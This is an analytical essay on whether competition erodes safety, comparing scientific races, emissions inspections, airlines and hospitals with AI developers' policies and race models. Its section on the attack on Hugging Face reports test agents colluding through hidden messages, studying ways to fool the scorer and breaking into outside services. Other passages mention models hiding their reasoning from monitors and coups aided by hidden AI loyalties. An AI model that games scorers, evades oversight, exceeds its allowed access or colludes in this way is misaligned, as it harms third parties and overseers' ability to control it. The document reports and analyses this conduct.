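Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public database that scores each structure's quality by objective measures. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this database to study whether competition makes scientists less careful.

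They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts that a team could have known before starting, such as which organism the protein comes from. They compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising projects were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

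Hill and Stein checked whether the link between promise and poor quality arose because the most important proteins are the hardest to work on. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity made little difference. The link was also weaker among publicly funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures, and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the explanation, the link should have been just as strong for these groups. In a survey experiment across several fields, they also randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed they had strong competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

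This is better evidence than the race game that competition itself causes people to cut corners, because the amount of competition varied. It also shows that competition can have this effect even when the winner doesn't take everything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lose a race receive 21% fewer citations, so they still get most of the reward.

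An AI developer deciding when to release a model must similarly weigh improving it against the risk that someone else will be first. Biologists can correct a poor structure by repeating the experiment for about $120,000, but nobody can undo a serious AI accident that way. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating experiments, at an estimated total cost of $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971.

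### Vehicle inspections

In many places, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and most of the harm from a polluting car falls on other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests in New York State. The state fixes the price of a test, but garages can still compete by being lenient. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages earn far more from repairs than from tests.

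Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a garage raised a car's chance of passing by less than 0.1 percentage points. Since about 93% of cars passed anyway, that is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect is tiny, but it appears where garages stood to gain from cheating. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had little effect on results for cars built from 2001 onward, whose tests were harder to manipulate, or for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. It had a stronger effect on new garages, which still had to win customers.

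The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies each local market has. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examined more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a new company entered a market, the existing stations' pass rates rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Pass rates on the smog test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution in the affected markets rose by about 20%.

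Existing stations began to grow more lenient at least six months before the new company opened, apparently because they wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice. In this case, the mere threat of competition, which Schumpeter thought disciplined firms, made them less honest.

The rise was largest where a monopoly gained its first rival, and further rivals added little. This may explain the tiny effect in New York, where many garages already had competitors. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied Bennett's method to Santiago, which has many stations, despite clear signs of cheating. A study that compares only competitive markets can therefore miss most of the harm from competition. A comparison of today's leading AI developers would have the same problem, since all of them have close rivals.

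Barahona and colleagues explain the cheating with a model in which two stations can be in a stag hunt. Suppose a town's inspections bring in 100 in total, a lenient station gets two-thirds of the customers when its rival is honest, and the risk of losing its license costs a lenient station 30% of its revenue. These numbers are invented but fit the model.

| | Rival is honest | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
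| **Station is honest** | 50 | 33 |
| **Station is lenient** | 47 | 35 |

These payoffs form a stag hunt. If the risk cost less than 25% of revenue, leniency would be more profitable whatever the rival did, and if it cost more than 33%, honesty would be. The actual stations became lenient as soon as they had competition. If they were in a stag hunt, they ended up in the worse equilibrium, even though some towns had only two stations. But we don't know how large the risk seemed to them, so they may have been in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

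### Airlines and hospitals

Competition seems to have done less damage in the airline industry. The Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* explains that the American government controlled each airline's routes and fares until 1978, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety. Congress then let airlines compete on routes and fares but kept the safety rules. If competition had led airlines to neglect maintenance or training, we would expect more accidents.

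A passenger's risk of dying on an American domestic jet flight fell from about 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. But flying had been getting safer for decades, so competition may not have caused the improvement. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, the economist Nancy Rose extended the earlier trend and found that accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to it or slightly below it. Competition therefore seems to have caused no large loss of safety in those years.

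Financial pressure may still have affected safety at individual airlines. Among some groups of carriers, lower profits were associated with more accidents. Deaths might also have fallen further without the new airlines that entered after 1978. Fatal accidents are so rare that a few years of data can't rule out a small effect.

Competition in health care can have both good and bad effects. Bennett and colleagues, citing a review by the economist Gaynor, write that providers can lose customers over aspects of quality such as health outcomes. This gives a hospital with rivals more reason to treat its patients well. But one of those colleagues, Jason Snyder, had found in earlier work that competing liver-transplant centers exaggerated how ill their patients were, admitting some to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list.

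Each transplant center served its own patients at the expense of patients elsewhere. Snyder found little overall effect on health, because rival centers exaggerated too, so the livers went to much the same people as if everyone had been honest. Competing AI developers can't count on the harms from their risk-taking to cancel out. If two developers each release a model that helps criminals break into computers, the second release adds to the damage.

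### Who suffers and who can tell

Whether the harm falls on customers or outsiders explains much of this evidence. An airline that neglects safety endangers its own passengers, crew and planes. A garage that passes cars that should fail emissions tests pleases its customers, but the extra pollution harms the public.

The Chilean inspections allow a comparison within a single industry, because the same stations tested cars for both pollution and safety. Competition raised pass rates on each test by about 5 points, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents to match the increase in pollution. They suggest that drivers notice faulty brakes even after passing the test, and then repair them or drive more carefully. A driver has no such reason to fix the exhaust. (Accidents have many other causes, so a small effect could be hard to detect.)

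This supports the argument that market discipline can protect AI customers, but it also gives reason to doubt that market discipline can protect anyone else. Some customers may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, just as drivers prefer a lenient garage, and a developer that satisfies them may expose other people to harm.

Making quality visible helps only if customers reward it. Quality scores for protein structures are public, but scientists still rush because they value credit for being first more than a better score. Publishing safety tests of AI models could similarly have little effect if buyers care mainly about which model is most capable.

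A minimum standard set by a regulator is a more direct solution, but the regulator must be able to tell when a company breaks it. New York audited inspection garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licenses, yet garages there still responded to competition by being more lenient. In Chile, officials visit each station about once a week. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. It is harder for an airline to hide a crash than for a garage to hide a lenient inspection.

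Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by fitting cars with devices that detected a test and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition between carmakers to more cheating on emissions. A minimum standard for AI could similarly fail if developers tuned their models to pass the required tests without making them safer in ordinary use.

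Firms that test AI models are in much the same position as the inspection garages. If developers can choose their testers, a strict tester may lose work to a lenient one, and adding more testers could make this worse. Barahona and colleagues propose assigning each driver to a garage, and a government could assign testers to AI developers in the same way.

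## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

In Chile, economists could compare how the same inspection stations behaved before and after a rival arrived. Nobody can make that comparison for AI developers. The evidence comes from their published safety policies, the delays they announce and what their employees tell reporters. But when a developer shortens a test or holds back a model, it may be reacting to its rivals, a technical problem, the law or publicity.

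These explanations predict different behavior. A developer reacting to rivals should be more careful when it has a comfortable lead. A technical problem would delay a monopolist too. A developer obeying the law should do less where the law doesn't apply, and one that wants publicity should prefer precautions that are cheap and easy to see.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers days to check new models for dangerous abilities. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, recalled having six months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

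Both explanations could be true. OpenAI could help distinguish between them by publishing the tests it planned for each model and the dates on which it finished, shortened or dropped them. If automation explains the change, the same tests should take less time, whereas if rivalry does, dropped tests should be more common when a competitor was about to release a model.

The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

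The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected its rivals' behavior to affect its own standards, since a monopolist would have no use for it, but it is not evidence that OpenAI ever lowered those standards. The clause resembles the strategy of copying a rival's last move in Han and colleagues' race model. It could discourage a developer from making a careless release, because the developer would know that its advantage might not last. But with several developers, one careless release could give all the others a reason to relax their own standards.

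Some developers also released models without the usual safety report. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model, and xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025. Writing a report costs very little compared with training a model, so expense is a poor explanation for these delays and omissions. A company in a hurry might release a model before finishing any tests it could report, and the dates of the tests would show whether this happened. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so publishing one is now weaker evidence that a developer is careful by choice.

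### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, listed safeguards that its models would need as they became more dangerous. The company promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put those safeguards in place in time (quoted in PC Gamer). In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update so far.

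Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason. The company argues in its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

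When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave technical reasons. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had described the highest level of security against theft of a model's weights as "currently not possible".

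Rivalry explains Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to wait better than technical difficulty alone does. Technical difficulty explains why the company could not promise to meet the highest standards soon, but a developer without rivals could pause until those standards became achievable. It would lose revenue during the pause but still have its market afterwards.

The timing of the rewrite also suggests that the old rules were about to matter more. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below one of the thresholds for AI that can do AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be sure of this. Under the old rules, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case about the model's risks, but not to pause automatically. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, so its minutes could show whether the company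 expected the old rules to stop its training while competitors continued.

Anthropic now commits to delaying only under certain conditions. The first three rows of the table summarize its list, and the fourth describes the case missing from it.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
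| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

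Anthropic's conditions closely follow the theory of races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer, and Anthropic promises to delay while it has a significant lead. It also promises to be careful if its rivals are, as a player in a stag hunt would be. But it makes no promise for a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries people who fear a race to the bottom. Anthropic also warns that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

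Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any situation. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company activated part of its safety policy in November, just before it sold shares to the public. The new version of the policy therefore still has some effect.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced safeguards to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost. It still promises to maintain or improve them, but it dropped the promise that could have made it lose its place among the leading developers.

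The change may also have made cooperation harder. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends on trust, so a broken promise can make cooperation harder even if the company had good reasons for breaking it. However, a company that openly drops a promise it doesn't expect to keep is easier to trust than one that leaves the promise in its policy.

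### What employees say

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, on a dispute inside both companies that more than two dozen sources described. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes the central claim about the companies' most powerful internal models, that many employees "no longer believe they can be safely released". Some sources thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, according to Parekh, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

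Most of the dangers these sources described are technical. More capable models are better at cheating to get rewards, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or show the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. A developer with no competitors would have the same problems. Only the fear about executives directly concerns commercial pressure, and it is a prediction about what they will do. Two dozen sources also can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees.

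OpenAI and Anthropic both replied that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. A list of the releases that safety staff opposed, and what happened next in each case, would be better evidence than either the fears or the replies. Anthropic already has part of such a record, because employees can report breaches of its policy anonymously and the board receives a summary every quarter.

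凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026) relays a Financial Times report based on interviews with more than 20 researchers, investors, academics and policy specialists. Several thought that the pace of progress and the rivalry between companies made developers more likely to cut back on safety measures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that competition pushes companies to cut corners. Critics in the same report suspected the leading companies of warning about extreme risks because this could bring regulation that smaller competitors can't afford.

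Keeping a model inside the company removes the pressure to release it early, but it doesn't make the model safe. In the most serious incident of 2026, most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Each AI agent, a model that carries out a task on its own, had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

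METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that some agents had received unintentionally impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

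Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they began to study the scorer and look for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

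OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents first left a message in the software store on May 12, and that an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the store, but the leaders handling the problem didn't understand what the messages meant. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

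This looks like a technical and organizational failure that could also have happened at a company without competitors. OpenAI had included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Competition may still have contributed if OpenAI restarted the tests quickly to avoid delaying a release. The company's messages and schedules from late May to July 8 could show whether anybody asked for a longer investigation and whether a deadline prevented one.

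METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover how effective the company's safeguards or its response were. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed on its subject with the investigators, and the agreement left out both topics (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR acknowledges that, while drafting the report, its team considered whether a harsh one would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

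Soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, METR had already called for AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reports. A single search may not be enough. Anthropic first checked about 141,000 test records for similar break-ins and missed one from January 2026. According to 凤凰网, the company found it after extending the search to about 481 million records.

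### OpenAI's two-week pause

On July 20, the day after the alarm, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents' code during training. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

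OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its agents for signs of misbehavior, and it estimates that this ongoing monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for research, so this is a clear example of safety work that slows development.

On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might pose a "critical" cybersecurity risk, the highest level in its framework. It moved work on Astra into more secure facilities and had to postpone much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of AI chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week.

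That sounds like a dramatic slowdown, but OpenAI gave most of the chips to other models, whose share of the work rose by 17.2%. This made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that for every 100 chips used for this kind of training the week before, about 25 had been working on Astra-class models. That number dropped to about 10, while the number working on other models rose from 75 to about 88. So the total fell by only about 2%. (The figures cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed, and Astra's use of chips had already fallen during the pause.)

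The move slowed work on the model that OpenAI considered most dangerous, as the safeguards were meant to do. It probably slowed the company as a whole much less. OpenAI concludes that when a rule blocks one use of computing power, researchers will find another. Competition would encourage this, but a monopolist with expensive chips would also want to keep them in use.

The pause shows that OpenAI could stop important work for two weeks during a close race. Security best explains the decision, because the company could not safely keep using facilities that its own agents had broken into. Publicity may have contributed, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16 and OpenAI admitted its involvement on July 21, the day after the shutdown. But publicity alone would not explain why OpenAI was still holding back its largest training run four weeks later.

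How OpenAI decided to resume is a better test of competitive pressure. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the first signs of critical risk, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in the critical-risk category. If the company had written down its release conditions before August 7, outsiders could check whether Astra met them or whether OpenAI changed them to fit the schedule.

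OpenAI's rivals did not immediately follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. By September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. His two reasons for slowing down were the incident and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

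*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests that an AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer then has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but too little reason to be careful itself, because its rivals would share the damage to reputation if it caused a disaster.

### Models held back or made weaker

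In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic gave a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Concern about misuse is a plausible explanation for Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos generally, since Epoch AI later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A lead of that size would also have reduced the competitive disadvantage of waiting. But announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release is also good advertising, and the company may have lacked the chips to serve everyone. The preview cost $125 per million tokens (the word fragments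 used to measure a model's output), about three times the highest public price that Parekh gives for November. Records of Anthropic's spare computing capacity in April would help to distinguish between these explanations.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November that it was holding back its next model. If investors took the delay as a sign of a strong model or a responsible company, it may have hurt Anthropic less than race models predict. But share prices move for many reasons, and a one-day rise doesn't show that investors would respond as well to a longer delay.

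Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain.

This precaution makes more sense for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Once people can download a model, the developer can't monitor them or block their requests, so it has to limit dangerous abilities beforehand. Removing the material could put off customers who use AI to defend their own systems, so competition alone would favor leaving it in. Moonshot may have removed it because of regulators, its reputation or concern about safety. Its correspondence with Chinese regulators would show whether they had asked for the change. Having outsiders try to retrain the model on hacking material would show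 how much protection the removal provides.

### Resistance to misuse and safety grades

Developers have also made their models harder to misuse. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. The institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

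In October 2026, Anthropic met a related goal almost three months early. It had promised to automate the search for jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to do so at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it compared the two using its bounty programs from April to September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

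These gains are evidence against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which developers cut every kind of safety effort. But competition may not have caused them, because even a monopolist would have some reason to build such safeguards. They protect a developer from lawsuits and bad publicity, and they let it sell a powerful model that it might otherwise have to withhold.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The grades predate Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's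 pause, and they partly measure how much a company publishes.

All eight companies faced strong competition, so rivalry alone can't explain why some got better grades than others. The companies with the best models also got the best grades. Being ahead may make it easier to be cautious, but the leaders also have more money and public attention, which could explain their grades too. Following one company over time would be more informative. For example, records of how much time and computing power Google spent on safety as it climbed from tenth place to third in the fall of 2026 would show whether it cut back on safety work to catch up.

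## Whether fewer developers would be safer

If rivalry makes developers less careful, having fewer of them could make AI development safer. A government could reduce their number by approving mergers, restricting who may train the largest models, or combining existing companies into one national project. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding teams usually raises the risk, and Gan finds that each developer races harder when it has more rivals. But a single developer would hold a great deal of power, and nobody with comparable skill would be checking its work.

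### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety delays AGI but makes a disaster less likely. A disaster hurts every firm, whoever causes it. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

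The same pattern appears in an example with invented numbers. The first firm to build AGI gains 1 if the AGI is safe, and every firm loses 1 if it isn't. The chance of disaster equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed, so if the winner spent 20% on speed, the chance of disaster is 20%. Each firm's hazard rate of reaching AGI is the share it spends on speed times its total resources. The industry's resources total 1, and firms discount the future at 10% a year.

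| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years |
| 6 | 28% | 3.6 years |

A firm that moves resources from speed to safety makes its own AGI safer, but also makes it more likely that a less careful rival builds AGI first. A firm with no rivals doesn't face this risk. Most of the harm comes from adding the first rival, as it did in the Chilean inspection markets, so going from six firms to three improves safety much less than going from two to one.

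The single firm still runs a 14% risk because it counts only its own loss. If it also had to pay for damage to outsiders, and that damage were eight times the value of the prize, it would cut the risk to about 4%. A merger therefore does not remove the need for liability.

### Why firms race for something they expect to lose from

In the model, firms expect to gain from AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though they expect to lose.

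In the example, the critical number is three. With three firms, AGI is safe 75% of the time and each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning, so racing brings each an average gain of 0.25. The 25% chance of losing 1 cancels this out exactly. With six firms that have resources of 1 each, each firm loses 0.16 on average by racing. If one dropped out, it would lose 0.27, because the other five would continue and it would no longer have a chance at the prize. If all six dropped out, none would lose anything.

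UChicago Harris (2026) suggests that this could explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about AI while spending billions on building it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure to keep up. That is plausible, but a leader who thinks his own company is the careful one would do the same even in an industry below the critical number, so we can't tell from the warnings whether the AI industry is above or below that number.

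A worse disaster lowers the critical number. If a disaster cost each firm half the value of the prize, the number in the example would be four. If it cost twice the value of the prize, the number would be 2.5, and three firms would be too many.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that, in a similar race, a worse catastrophe would deter nobody. Every player suffers the catastrophe, so its size cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. Its size does matter in the example here, because a firm that speeds up makes its own AGI more dangerous. With six firms, doubling the loss from a catastrophe would cut the risk from 29% to 21%.

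### When more resources make firms safer

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that doing so makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it. The next table shows the chance of disaster in the example when each firm has its own resources.

| Number of firms | Each firm has 0.1 | Each firm has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
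| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

A firm with few rivals wants to reach AGI. If it is short of resources, it faces a long wait and will sacrifice some safety to shorten it. If it has ten times the resources, the wait is short anyway, so it can be careful.

In a crowded industry, each firm would rather AGI came later. When all the firms are short of resources, one firm can noticeably delay AGI by holding back, which gives it a reason to do so. When they all have plenty of resources, its rivals will reach AGI soon whatever it does, so holding back mostly means losing.

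This complicates proposals to limit computing power. In the example, cutting each firm's resources by 90% lowers the risk slightly when there are six firms but raises it from 14% to 22% when there is only one. The limit would still delay AGI in both cases, and governments might use that time well. Dziuda therefore suggests, in comments to UChicago Harris, that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

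The effect of a merger also depends on how much the merged firm keeps. Two firms with 0.5 each run a 22% risk. If they merge and keep everything, the risk falls to 14%. If the merged firm sells 90% of its chips to save money, the risk returns to 22%, though AGI takes far longer to arrive.

### Commitments and public projects

UChicago Harris reports that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer path, because its competitors slow down too in response. In its example, two firms with equal resources each spend 21% of them on speed. If one could commit to 17%, the other would drop to 20%, and both would be better off. But the committing firm would gain only 4%, while its rival would gain about a third, so each would prefer the other to go first. The rival must also believe the commitment, which may be harder now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

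A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The example gives this idea weaker support. If a public project with resources of 1 spends only 5% of them on speed, the overall risk falls from 21% to 20% because the project sometimes wins, but the two private firms become slightly less careful because they have one more rival. They might be more careful if the public project promised to share its technology with the losers. A government that fell behind in the race could also come under pressure to stop being careful.

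All of this assumes that outsiders set the total amount of resources. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, instead models a race in which the winner takes most of the revenue and firms respond by investing too much. Having fewer firms might then reduce the total as well as change how it is divided.

Overinvestment can also end in a crash. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could then absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first. A slowdown might have a similar effect. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others were trying to catch up. The industry could therefore have fewer developers, with nothing in place to ensure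 that the remaining ones are careful.

### Why two developers might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the model's three creators, finds instead that a single developer is safest, that two are the most dangerous, and that the risk falls as more join.

In this model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted AI, so a developer with looser restrictions than its rivals adds to the danger, while one with tighter restrictions loses customers without making anybody safer. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same restrictions.

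If a developer loosens its safety standards a little further, its chance of winning rises in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.14 for six, because a small improvement is less likely to beat five rivals than one. Polborn notes that the developer's own loss in a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of rivals.

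The next table shows the chance of catastrophe in the model's safest equilibrium when the prize is worth a tenth of what each developer would lose in a catastrophe.

| Number of developers | A 5% stronger AI beats a single rival 54% of the time | A 5% stronger AI beats a single rival 81% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 40% |
| 6 | 4% | 37% |

(Polborn's simplified formula gives 29% for the bottom right cell. But at that level, a developer could gain by loosening its restrictions by another 10%, so it isn't an equilibrium. The figures in the table satisfy the model's full condition.)

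Safety depends far more on how decisive a small advantage is than on the number of developers. The developer that most wants to win determines how safe the safest equilibrium can be, and there is always a worse equilibrium in which nobody imposes any restrictions because nobody else does. A seventh developer would make things safer only if it were no more eager to win than the other six, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is unusually reckless.

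The two models differ mainly in where the danger comes from. In the example based on the later model, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a firm with many rivals knows that its own carelessness will probably never matter. In Polborn's model, any developer can cause the catastrophe, so each one that loosens its restrictions raises the risk by the full amount. Polborn's assumption fits an AI that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The later model's assumption fits better if the danger begins only when somebody finishes the first AGI.

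### What a single developer could do with its power

Firms in both models want profit and fear disaster, but neither model includes the risk that a firm tries to take over a country. Researchers at the organization Forethought consider this risk the main argument against having one developer. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they expect a single project to reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also do that and teams inside the project might still compete. Their best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain.

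Competitors can expose one another's misconduct and publish flaws in one another's models. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. The government might let many companies adapt and resell the project's models, or limit the project's rights to lobby and to buy media companies. Forethought objects that a powerful project could get such policies changed more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors.

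Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The summary *AI-enabled coups* points out that today even dictators rely on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. Leaders could replace many of those people with AI systems that surpass the best human experts and are loyal only to them. Someone could also build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that the army or civil service later uses, or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems.

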